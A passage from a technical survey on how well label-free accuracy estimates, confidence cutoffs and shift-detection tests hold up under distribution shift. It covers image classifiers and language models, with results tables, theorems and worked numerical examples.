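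Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from perfect ranking the selective classification gap and found that it widens under shift. As they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, accuracy among the answered images fell further below the best possible value for each coverage level. The gap also widened when they moved a tumour classifier to a new hospital. A user who scales up the source error rates to match a higher estimated total may therefore still underestimate the risk among confident answers, if the shift has also placed more of the errors among them.

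Recalibration can't fix this if it preserves the order of the scores. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested language models with a confidence map fitted on one dataset and applied to another. The map never reversed the order of two scores, so applying it to the new dataset moved the cutoff but didn't change the ranking. Changing the ranking requires new information. Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging five independently trained networks gave the largest improvement, reducing the gap more than temperature scaling did.

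Heng and Soh derive what an ideal score would look like. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the model answers correctly and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, abstaining where $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ is low gives the lowest selective risk at any coverage. If $A$ is the model's accuracy,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{right} \mid x]}{\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid x]} = \frac{A}{1-A}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

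so the ideal score ranks questions by the model's chance of being right on each one. Under covariate shift that chance does not change for a fixed model, so the ideal ranking carries over and only the cutoff has to move. A real score gives the same 0.85 to a geography question and a harder chemistry question, and this is where the shift does its damage.

Heng and Soh approximate the ideal by comparing an input's distance from training examples that the model got right with its distance from those it got wrong. Combining these distances with scores from the model's outputs worked better than existing scores in their tests under covariate shift. A better score can also make an imperfect cutoff safer. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a small language model exceeded a 10% budget in 15 of 27 shifted tests with softmax confidence, and in 5 with a learned score and the same cutoff rule.

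Another approach drops the single cutoff and uses the new inputs to decide where to abstain. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues that takes labelled source examples and unlabelled new ones. It searches for classifiers that fit the source data but whose predictions differ from the model's on some new inputs, and abstains on those inputs. Under assumptions including that the correct classifier belongs to a known family, Rejectron keeps the error on the new inputs below $2\epsilon^*$ and abstains on less than a fraction $\epsilon^*$ of source inputs, where $\epsilon^*$ shrinks as the samples grow. There is no limit on how often it abstains in the new domain, and it may have to abstain on nearly all new inputs if they are unlike anything in the source data.

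## Kinds of shift that mislead the estimates without warning

The cutoffs so far assume that the most confident answers are the least likely to be wrong. In the running example, 350 new answers score 0.9 or more, and at the source error rate of 2%, 7 of them would be wrong. If 60 are wrong instead, the error rate in that band is 17%, but coverage, average confidence and the number of answers below the ATC threshold stay the same, because none of them depends on which answers are right.

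If the other bands keep their source error rates, the model makes about 194 errors in total. ATC's estimate of 180 is off by 1.4 points, which would count as a success in most published comparisons. But a user who scales the source error rates to fit that estimate sets the cutoff at 0.82 and gets a selective risk of about 14%, nearly three times the budget.

A user could have noticed the problem on Camelyon17 from the scattered agreement rates, but the failure on CIFAR-10.2 gave no warning. Whether a user can detect a failure depends partly on what they can compute. Someone with only answers and scores can run fewer checks than someone who also has a second model or the network's internal features. Even when a check detects a change, the cause may be harmless.

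### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

When the right answer to a question changes but the question doesn't, every label-free estimate stays the same, as in the two-worlds argument. The accuracy estimate is then usually too high, because a model trained on the old answers gets fewer questions right. A second model trained on the same data repeats the outdated answer, so checking whether the two models agree only makes the user more confident in that answer.

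Concept shift can also look like an ordinary change in the inputs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same observed shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data. Suppose a hospital's recorded blood pressures rise by ten points and its model predicts more illness. The model may be right if the patients are sicker. But if a new cuff reads ten points too high, each recorded pressure now belongs to a healthier patient than before, and the predictions are wrong.

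Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each kind of change on labeled data and measuring its effect on accuracy. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. The user still has to find out which mechanism changed, and the hospital's maintenance log may be more useful for that than its data.

### Label shift mistaken for covariate shift

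In the blood-test example, a user could see that the scores had changed but not which kind of shift had changed them. If the user assumes the wrong kind, importance weighting can make the estimates too high or too low.

Confidence optimal transport estimates a model's error rate as the gap between the model's outputs and the source mix of labels, so it can be badly wrong when that mix changes. Suppose 15% of the people in the source photographs are blond, and everyone in the new photographs is. A model that recognizes all of them answers "blond" every time, which is 85 points away from the source mix, so its estimated error rate is 85% when the true rate is zero. Another model that answers "blond" for only 15% of them matches the source mix exactly, so its estimated error rate is zero when the true rate is 85%.

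Yu and colleagues found almost this reversal in *ODP-Bench*. The method's rank correlation with true accuracy was −0.922 on CelebA photographs of blond men and −0.960 on photographs of waterbirds with land behind them. They suggest this happens because the method assumes that the label mix changes little. A user who only monitors the mix of predicted classes would make the same mistake, trusting the less accurate model and investigating the more accurate one.

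### New subpopulations and inputs far from the training data

ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 7 to 18 points on the new subpopulations in *BREEDS*. Errors of this kind tend to be overestimates, partly because of how softmax confidence works. A classifier's last layer draws boundaries between the classes it knows, and confidence is low near a boundary and grows with distance from it. An input unlike any known class can therefore get high confidence if it lies far from the boundaries. With two classes, an input whose raw output is 2 gets a confidence of 88%, and one three times as far from the boundary gets 99.8%, even if no training example was anywhere near it.

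Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, add a check for this. They take the network's internal features $h(x)$ just before the last layer and compute the average distance to the $K = 25$ nearest training examples $n_1, \dots, n_K$:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h(x) - h(n_k)\rVert_2$$

The distance limit is the value that 99% of held-out source inputs stay below. The estimated accuracy is the share of new inputs that are within the limit and score above the ATC threshold. Inputs beyond the limit count as errors, which makes the estimate slightly pessimistic by design, since 1% of source inputs lie beyond it too.

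The same check works with agreement between training runs. An answer counts as correct if two runs agree on it and the input is within the distance limit. The table gives average estimation errors in percentage points, using a separate distance limit for each class.

| New domain | ATC | ATC with distance | Agreement | Agreement with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 16.0 | 34.6 | 15.6 |
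| PACS, photographs to other styles | 46.0 | 26.2 | 42.4 | 27.8 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 18.0 | 14.5 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 16.7 | 14.5 | 23.5 | 21.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| iWildCam | 7.2 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

The check helps most when the new images look nothing like the old ones. It removes only a few points on the new subpopulations, presumably because the network places many unfamiliar animals and objects close to ones from its training data. These inputs have high confidence and a short distance, so the failure goes undetected.

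Some of the remaining errors on PACS are underestimates instead. Many drawings and cartoons lie beyond the distance limit, and the method counts them all as wrong, so the estimate can be too low. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that an unnecessary audit is better than unwarranted trust, which is reasonable for a cautious user. On iWildCam, the distance limit was poor because the held-out source photographs lacked some of the animal species.

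Distance is also useful for abstention because each input has its own distance. Suppose 45 of the 60 wrong answers in the top band lie beyond the limit and no right answers do. Abstaining on those 45 leaves 15 errors in 305 answers, or 4.9%. Roschewitz and Glocker tested only accuracy estimates, so it is still an open question how cleanly distance separates right from wrong answers above a cutoff.

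### Shortcuts that every model learned

For the CelebA classifiers that used sex as a shortcut for hair colour, confidence and agreement both overestimated accuracy on blond men. Distance may not help either, since a blond man's photograph can be close to those of dark-haired men.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the estimates were poor because the group was narrow. They estimated accuracy separately for each of the seven kinds of object in PACS, which also gives narrow groups but without a strong shortcut. Rank correlations were between 0.74 and 0.88 for ATC and between 0.68 and 0.92 for agreement, so the broken shortcut seems to be the main cause of the poor estimates.

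### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal and colleagues found a related failure that begins with wrong labels in the training data. Suppose one feature determines the right answer and hundreds of others are irrelevant. A training example with a wrong label contradicts the useful feature, so a model can fit it only by giving weight to irrelevant features that happen to single it out. More data adds correct examples, which improve accuracy on the source domain, but it also adds wrong labels to memorize, so the model spreads weight over more irrelevant features. Those weights do little harm on the source domain, but their effects add up if the new domain shifts the irrelevant features in an unfavorable direction.

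Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a classifier that predicts the sign of a weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$. Let $m$ be the number of irrelevant features with nonzero weight. The shift adds an independent random amount $\delta_i$ to each of them, with mean $\nu_i$ and a spread of at most $\sigma$, and leaves the useful features alone. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each of the $m$ weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$.
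- The shift pushes against positive answers on average, with $-\sum_i w_i\nu_i \ge \gamma\sum_i |w_i|$ for some $\gamma > 0$.
- Positive answers have small margins, so that $\langle w,x\rangle$ is never above some $C \le \tau\gamma m$.

The shift then reverses a positive answer with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

For example, if 100 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and margins of at most 3, the shift lowers the sum by at least 5 on average and flips at least 86% of positive answers. With 50 such features, the minimum average drop is 2.5, which is less than the largest margin, so the theorem gives no guarantee. With 200, a flip is practically certain. A corollary covers cases where only some inputs have small margins and the shift pushes in more than one direction.

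The theorem covers only accuracy on the new domain, and the link to source accuracy comes from experiments. In a simulation with 300 features, one of them useful, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift when 20% of the labels were wrong, and raised both when the labels were clean.

The next experiment used Colored MNIST, in which networks decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5 and the digit's colour is a partial clue to the label. The networks fitted the training data perfectly. Networks that did better on the source domain also did better on the new one when few labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

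In the largest experiment, researchers fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images whose labels were correlated with region. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5, the networks that fitted every training label tended to have lower accuracy on the new domain if they had higher accuracy on the source. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker among networks that were trained on corrupted labels and did not fit them all. A carefully made dataset has far fewer wrong labels, so the experiment shows that the reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

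A user who picks the model with the highest source accuracy could therefore pick the worst one for the new domain. The unlabelled inputs may not show this, and Sanyal and colleagues did not test whether the slope of the agreement line changes with that of the accuracy line. The training record is a better clue, because a model that fits 100% of a training set known to contain wrong labels has memorized some of them.

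### Results by kind of shift

*ODP-Bench* compares ten estimators on 29 new domains, 27 of images and two of text, which is broad enough to show where estimators fail. Six of the estimators are ATC, difference of confidences, agreement lines, the nuclear norm and two versions of confidence optimal transport. The other four are newer and include neighbourhood invariance, which measures how often an answer stays the same when the image changes slightly, and the dispersion score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the network's feature space.

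The table shows the estimators' rank correlations, averaged within each kind of shift. The last column gives the average number of estimators with a correlation above 0.7, Yu and colleagues' threshold for an effective estimator.

| Kind of shift | Domains | ATC | Agreement | Optimal transport with thresholds | Effective estimators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | 4 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 6.0 |
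| Image style | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 4.0 |
| Data collection | 8 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| Camera location | 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| Time | 2 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| Image background (NICO++) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Laboratory batch (RxRx1) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6 |
| Demographics of online comments | 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 2 |
| Photographs chosen to fool a classifier | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1 |
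| Broken shortcuts | 3 | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.85 | 0.7 |

Most estimators do well on synthetic corruptions, the most common test in earlier papers, so published results make the methods look better than they are on natural shifts. But nine of the ten estimators worked on NICO++, a natural shift in which objects appear against unfamiliar backgrounds, while only two worked on the synthetically corrupted images of TinyImageNet-C. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because its shift is mostly in the inputs, with less concept shift than in similar collections.

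The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how far to trust the estimate. On corrupted images, neighbourhood invariance worked less well as the corruption got more severe. But many estimators did well on NICO++ and ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed from odd angles, even though both are strong shifts.

No method is a safe default either. On the three domains with broken shortcuts, only two of 30 correlations exceeded 0.7. The dispersion score had a correlation of 0.782 on the chest X-rays of CheXpert but −0.850 on the online comments. Difference of confidences had 0.825 on the waterbirds but −0.752 on CheXpert. Users would have to know which shortcut had broken to choose between the two methods, and they would then have little need for the estimate.

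A model's training also affects the estimates. On PACS, ATC ranked models better when they were pretrained without class labels, perhaps because such models are less overconfident. Agreement did best with ordinary supervised pretraining. Most estimators did worse on a larger network, but ATC did not.

### Correcting shared errors with an outside model

If all the models trained on the source data share a shortcut, evidence against it has to come from elsewhere. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses CLIP, a large network trained to match images with captions. Its method, called FRAP (fused reference alignment prediction), has three steps:

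1. Compute CLIP's similarity between each new image and each class name. Divide the similarities by a temperature, chosen so that CLIP's probabilities come as close as possible to those of the model under test.
2. Average the two sets of probabilities for each image, weighting each network by its confidence.
3. Score each image by $\sum_j p(j)\,\hat p(j)$, where $p$ is the tested model's probability for class $j$ and $\hat p$ is the average. Then set a threshold on source data and count the new images below it, as in ATC.

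Suppose the tested model gives a photograph 90% for "cat" and 10% for "fox", while CLIP gives 20% and 60%. With weights of 0.6 for the tested model and 0.4 for CLIP, the averages are 62% for "cat" and 30% for "fox". The image's score is 0.59, but it would have been 0.82 if CLIP had given the same probabilities as the tested model. A confident answer can therefore fall below the threshold because CLIP gives another class a higher probability.

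Over 18 test sets, FRAP's average estimation error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and about 8.5 for ATC. It had the lowest error on six of the 18. On new subpopulations in Living-17, FRAP was off by 5.4 points and the better version of ATC by 9.3. But on corrupted images from familiar Living-17 subpopulations, FRAP was off by 8.6 points and the better version of ATC by 5.4. On handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and plain difference of confidences by 2.0.

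The information in CLIP's output explains only part of the gain over ATC. When the researchers replaced that output with random numbers, the average error rose to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. With another outside network, SigLIP, the error was 7.3 points, and it fell to 5.7 when they used a fixed temperature instead of fitting one. The choice of outside model and its scaling therefore affects the error by more than FRAP's small lead over the earlier methods, and how to make that choice systematically remains an open question.

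None of the 18 test sets was built around a shortcut that fails in the new domain, which is where an outside model might help most. FRAP also assumes covariate shift and has only been tested on images. An outside model trained on data with the same shortcut or outdated facts would agree with the wrong prediction.

### Tests for input shift

Another approach is to decide only whether to raise an alarm, without producing an estimate. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" on unexpected inputs. They compared ways to detect a shift and got the best results by running a trained classifier on both domains and testing whether its outputs have the same distribution.

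In the running example, the share of answers scoring 0.9 or more fell from 50% to 35%. With 1,000 questions from each domain, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million, so the test detects a shift. It gives the same result whether 7 or 60 of the 350 highest-scoring answers are wrong. With enough data, the test also detects trivial changes.

The test can also miss serious changes, because a classifier's outputs only summarize its inputs. If the network produces the same outputs for blond men as for dark-haired men, replacing one group with the other doesn't change the outputs, so the test can't detect the shift.

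### Tests for harmful shift

Ginsberg and colleagues designed the Detectron, which they describe in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, to react only when a shift could hurt the model. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to give the right answers on source data and to contradict the model on the new inputs. With $n$ new inputs, each contradiction earns $1/(n+1)$ as much as a right source answer, so all of them together are worth less than one source answer.
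2. Set aside the inputs it managed to contradict and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in all.
3. Record the share of new inputs that any of the classifiers contradicted.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times with fresh source inputs in place of the new ones. Raise the alarm if the share from step 3 is higher than in 95% of these runs.

If many functions fit the source data equally well but disagree about the new inputs, the source data don't determine the correct answers for those inputs. A second version of the test compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread.

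The Detectron needs the training data and new training for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called D3M that avoids both requirements. During the original training, D3M learns a probability distribution over the network's last-layer outputs. It then draws many alternative sets of answers from that distribution, finds the set that disagrees most with the model, and compares that disagreement rate with its usual range on source data.

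The table shows how often each test detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, given 10 or 50 new inputs. The heart-disease records come from different hospitals.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
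| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% | 38% | 69% |

The Detectron can detect the new hospital in Camelyon17 from only ten tissue images. The methods in the first three rows allow 5% false alarms and D3M allows 10%, so the comparison favors D3M. D3M's results on the heart-disease records also varied widely between training runs.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance barely changed in later years, and D3M correctly raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups, performance dropped and D3M detected it.

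Neither test can detect a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs. Unlabelled data can show that the inputs changed but not that the right answers stayed the same, so Ginsberg and colleagues are only half right when they write that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that can be identified without labels. The Detectron may also miss a harmful shift when its family of classifiers is too simple to contain a good alternative to the model. Marchant and colleagues proved that minimising its training loss can also produce less disagreement than is possible, which makes it more likely to miss a shift.

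D3M can also miss a shift because it compares only the largest disagreement rate on each domain. Suppose one alternative classifier contradicts the model on 2% of source inputs and 12% of new ones, while another contradicts it on 15% of source inputs and 5% of new ones. The first classifier's increase is a clear warning, but the largest rate falls from 15% to 12%, so D3M raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in such cases an idealized D3M detects the shift about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however much data it has. Accurate models are safer because, if the alternatives are at least as accurate as the model on the source domain, their disagreement with it there is at most twice its error rate. For the model in the running example, that limit is still 20%.

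An alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen either. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which a rise in disagreement between two fixed classifiers would imply a loss of accuracy, but no shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by more than twice the total variation distance between the input distributions. That distance is by definition the most that any event's probability can change, including the probability that the two classifiers disagree.

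False alarms can also do harm. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and the Detectron quickly flagged images of people with darker skin. They warn that hospitals or agencies might respond by withholding a model from people missing from its training data, when it would be better to collect data about them.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small set of true labels with machine-generated labels for the remaining inputs. The monitor computes a lower bound on the error rate so far and raises an alarm when the bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds without any assumption about the shift. Because the calculation uses some true labels, the monitor can also detect concept shift, the largest blind spot of monitoring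 without labels, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in time.

### Warnings available for each kind of shift

| Shift | Estimators misled | Usual direction | Warning without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift, same inputs | All, including error bounds | Accuracy too high | None |
| Label shift taken for covariate shift | Importance weighting, optimal transport | Either | Inputs change, but the cause stays unclear |
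| New subpopulation | Confidence, agreement | Accuracy too high | Distance or a harmful-shift test, sometimes |
| Broken shortcut shared by all models | Confidence, agreement, optimal transport | Accuracy too high, rankings sometimes reversed | Perhaps an outside model without the shortcut |
| Memorized wrong labels, with irrelevant features that move | Any that assume better source accuracy carries over | Too high for the best source models | A perfect fit to noisy training data |
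| Inputs far from the training data | Confidence, agreement | Accuracy too high, or too low after a distance check | Distance from training examples |

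## Evidence from language models

Most of the failures so far come from image classifiers, which pick every answer from a fixed list. Language models can do this on multiple-choice questions, but they more often answer in free text. Different language models also train on much of the same text, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Rewording the prompt can change their confidence scores even when the questions stay the same.

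### Confidence and agreement in free text

A classifier gives one probability for its answer, but a language model gives one for each word. The simplest confidence score multiplies these probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every word has a probability of 95%, a three-word answer scores 0.86 and a ten-word answer 0.60, even if both are equally likely to be right. Different wordings of the same answer also divide the probability between them. If a model puts 90% of its probability on Paris, split evenly between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", each version scores 0.45. A new domain can therefore lower the scores just because its answers are longer or can be worded in more ways.

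Agreement is also harder to count, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. A common solution is to have a smaller model judge whether each answer implies the other, and count them as a match if both do. If that model misses a tenth of the real matches, an agreement rate of 80% is measured as 72%, which looks like a loss of accuracy.

Free text also makes agreement between models better evidence of accuracy, unless the models have learned the same mistake. Two models that are both wrong always agree on a yes-or-no question, but they can give different wrong answers to an open one. If two independent models are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, including 4% where both are wrong. On open questions, if their wrong answers never coincide, they agree 64% of the time and are right whenever they agree.

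### Early estimates for generated answers

In *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, Yao and Koller (2023) tested confidence-based estimates on generated text. They fine-tuned T5, a small language model, to translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning, such as database queries. They counted an output as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

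They compared the confidence-based estimates with a *discriminator*, a second language model that reads the sentence and the output and judges whether the output is correct. Its examples of wrong outputs came from versions of T5 saved before training finished. The table gives estimation errors in percentage points, and the last column is an average over five discriminators. The CFQ and COGS test sets combine familiar words and phrases in new ways, TOPv2 covers new topics, and AMR 2.0 comes from the source domain.

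| Test set | True accuracy | Average confidence | ATC | Discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, first split | 57.8% | 24.7 | 15.2 | 1.7 |
| CFQ, second split | 22.9% | 51.1 | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| COGS | 91.4% | 5.2 | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| TOPv2 | 73.0% | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| AMR 2.0 | 14.3% | 23.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

ATC estimated accuracy almost exactly on the source domain but overestimated it by 34 points on the second CFQ split. It had failed in much the same way on new subpopulations of images. The discriminators did far better, presumably because they used the output itself instead of the parser's confidence in it.

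A discriminator can estimate overall accuracy well and still be poor at filtering out wrong answers. On the second CFQ split, a discriminator built on T5 recognized 80.6% of the right outputs and 83.7% of the wrong ones. Because only 22.9% of the outputs were right, a system that answered whenever this discriminator approved would have been wrong in about 40% of its answers (its selective risk), even though the T5 discriminators' average estimate of overall accuracy was off by only 6 points.

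Yao and Koller also mention a 2023 method by Fu and colleagues for *in-context learning*, in which an LLM is given a few worked examples in its prompt but no further training. A second model, trained on other tasks with known answers, uses the LLM's confidence scores to predict its accuracy on a whole task. In tests with four LLMs and three collections of tasks, it beat every simpler estimate in 8 of 12 settings, though no method was reliable in all of them. The method's estimates were about as accurate as those from grading 40 answers per task. At a true accuracy of 80%, an estimate from 40 answers is off by about 5 points on average, which is the entire error budget in the running example.

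### Which fine-tuned copies make an agreement line work

Baek and colleagues found most of their agreement lines among networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuned copies of a model, by contrast, all start from the same pretrained weights and stay close to them. On a new domain, they may rely on what they learned in pretraining and make the same errors.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways to make the copies differ. Each copy gets a different random final layer, sees the training data in a different order, or trains on a different tenth of the data. The final layer, or head, turns the network's internal features into an answer. The language models are GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, both tiny by current standards, and the image model is CLIP. The table shows the average estimation error as a percentage of the true score.

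| Source of variety | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | SQuAD to Amazon reviews | SQuAD to Reddit posts | Sentence pairs, MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Agreement and accuracy reliably followed the same line only with the random final layer. With the other two sources of variety, the copies agreed almost as often on the new domain as on the source domain, so the agreement line lay close to the diagonal. Accuracy estimates from that line are close to the source accuracy, however hard the new domain is. For the model in the running example, the diagonal would give an estimate of 90%.

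The usual check, whether the agreement rates fall on a straight line, would not have detected this problem. In the CLIP tests, the rates fell close to a straight line with all three sources of variety, and only the slope and intercept were wrong. The same failure occurred on CIFAR-10.2, but here the cause is known and the user controls it.

Users who can't train many copies of a model can also download finished models from different developers and combine them. On the language tasks, fine-tuned models that had been pretrained on different text still fell on one accuracy line and one agreement line. But most of these tests used models with a separate final layer for the task, and an LLM that answers a prompt in words has no such layer to randomize.

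### Errors that language models share

Models from different developers are useful checks on each other only if they make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 on true-or-false statements, which shows that the models' mistakes overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), cited in *SHIFT-JEV*, found that LLM judges, which grade answers, and decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list, also err on the same items.

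The cost to an agreement estimate is easy to work out for yes-or-no questions. If two models each have error rate $e$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they disagree on a share

$$2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$$

of the questions. With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.25, the models disagree on 24% of questions instead of the 32% expected from independent errors. The formula for three independent classifiers would turn that into an accuracy of 86%, when the truth is 80%.

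An agreement line can still work when models share errors, if they share them to a similar degree on both domains. It is less likely to work when the errors are more correlated on the new domain. Suppose two models each err on 10% of source questions, with a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, so they agree on 86.5% of the questions. On the new domain each errs on 20% of questions, but the correlation is 0.6 because they learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages. Their agreement rises to 87.2% even though their error rate has doubled.

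This effect is weaker on open-ended questions, because two models that are both wrong agree only if they give the same wrong answer. We therefore need to know how often two models give the same wrong answer, and whether that rate changes between domains. A correlation of errors measured on one set of true-or-false statements can't tell us either.

### Calibrating a reasoning model from two answers

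A user with only one model can ask it the same question twice. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, built a calibration method on this, which they call BASC. It targets *self-consistency*, the chance that a fresh answer $A'$ to question $x$ means the same as the answer $a$ already given:

$$s(x,a) = \Pr[A' \text{ means the same as } a \mid x]$$

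Measuring this for one question takes many samples. Zollo and colleagues avoid that cost by pooling questions. Let $B$ be 1 if a single second answer matches the first and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be any score computed from the question and the first answer, such as the average word probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid u] = \mathbb{E}[s \mid u],$$

so one extra answer per question is enough to learn the average self-consistency at each score. If 200 questions have scores near 0.9 and the second answer matches the first on 140 of them, the calibrated confidence there is 70%. The method fits a rising step function to these matches. Once fitted, it needs only one answer per question.

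With enough calibration questions, the score is provably calibrated to self-consistency, so that answers scored 0.7 have an average self-consistency of about 70%. Single answers can still be far from that average. Whether the score also matches correctness depends on a second gap. If $C$ is the calibrated score and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\big| \;\le\; \big|\mathbb{E}[s \mid C] - C\big| + \big|\mathbb{E}[Z - s \mid C]\big|.$$

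Unlabelled questions can reduce the first term but not the second. If a model gives the same outdated answer in 95% of its samples when asked who is prime minister, its self-consistency is 95% and its accuracy on that question is zero.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on two mathematics datasets and three sets of factual questions. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points. In the columns marked "shift", the calibration questions came from another dataset. The learned score comes from a small model trained on the LLM's internal features to predict matches.

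| Confidence score | Maths | Factual questions | Maths, shift | Factual questions, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 10.2 | 29.3 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Word probability, calibrated by agreement | 4.5 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Learned score, calibrated by agreement | 4.6 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Share of 100 fresh answers that match | 3.7 | 14.4 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Trained and calibrated with labels | 3.8 | 6.4 | – | – |

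Calibration transferred poorly between datasets. Under the shift in mathematics, calibrated word probability did worse than raw word probability. Averaged over these shifts and shifts between languages, the learned score had a calibration error of 11.0 points, compared with 17.5 for raw word probability.

Calibrating BASC requires no correct answers, so a user who has questions from the new domain can calibrate it on those. For that user, the relevant columns are the ones without shift. Not needing labels is a real advantage over temperature scaling, which needs them from the source domain and relies on the calibration carrying over to the new one. In the experiments, calibrating BASC took two answers to each of 400 questions, plus somewhat more for some versions of the learned score.

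The remaining error comes from the gap between self-consistency and correctness. Sampling 100 fresh answers per question measures self-consistency almost exactly, yet on factual questions it still differed from accuracy by 14.4 points on average. The calibrated scores that take less compute look better on these questions because they are coarser, grouping overrated and underrated answers together so that the errors partly cancel. An error of 9 to 12 points is too large for a 5% error budget, while the 4.5 points on mathematics might be tolerable with a margin.

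Calibrating the word probability also leaves the order of the answers essentially unchanged, so it helps with abstention only by giving a better estimate of where the cutoff should be. The learned score improved the ranking. At abstention rates from 5% to 90%, it raised accuracy on the answered questions more than the other single-answer scores did, and its average confidence stayed closer to that accuracy. Zollo and colleagues ran these tests only without a shift.

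### A cutoff moved to harder questions

In July 2026, Salem and colleagues measured how selective risk changes when a language model's cutoff stays fixed but the questions change. In their most striking result, Qwen3-4B exceeded its 10% risk budget in 47% of trials after hard questions became more common.

The shift explains most of the 47%, but not all of it, because the same model exceeded the budget in 11% of trials with no shift, when the target was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to a loose bound on a small calibration set, but a loose upper bound should make the cutoff stricter. The test's design is a more likely cause. The procedure picks the most permissive cutoff that passes out of 100 candidates, without correcting for the number tried. Each trial also splits one fixed pool of questions in half, so a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more of them for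 the test half.

Salem and colleagues' remedy, HG-CRC, sets a separate cutoff for each difficulty group and falls back on a broader group where it can't certify a narrow one. Under the shift, it answered only 35% of the questions for Qwen3-4B. When they set a single cutoff to give the same coverage, the worst-off group exceeded the budget in 1% of trials with either method, so the protection came almost entirely from answering fewer questions. However, they took that coverage level from HG-CRC, and a user without labels would not otherwise know how many fewer questions to answer.

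The study also applied cutoffs set on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, to ARC, the school science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, a cutoff set on MMLU-Pro alone let the system answer 28.8% of the ARC questions, and reweighting the MMLU-Pro answers raised that to about 38%. The table shows the coverage with labels from the new domain.

| Labels used to set the cutoff | 25 new labels | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
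|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domain only | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
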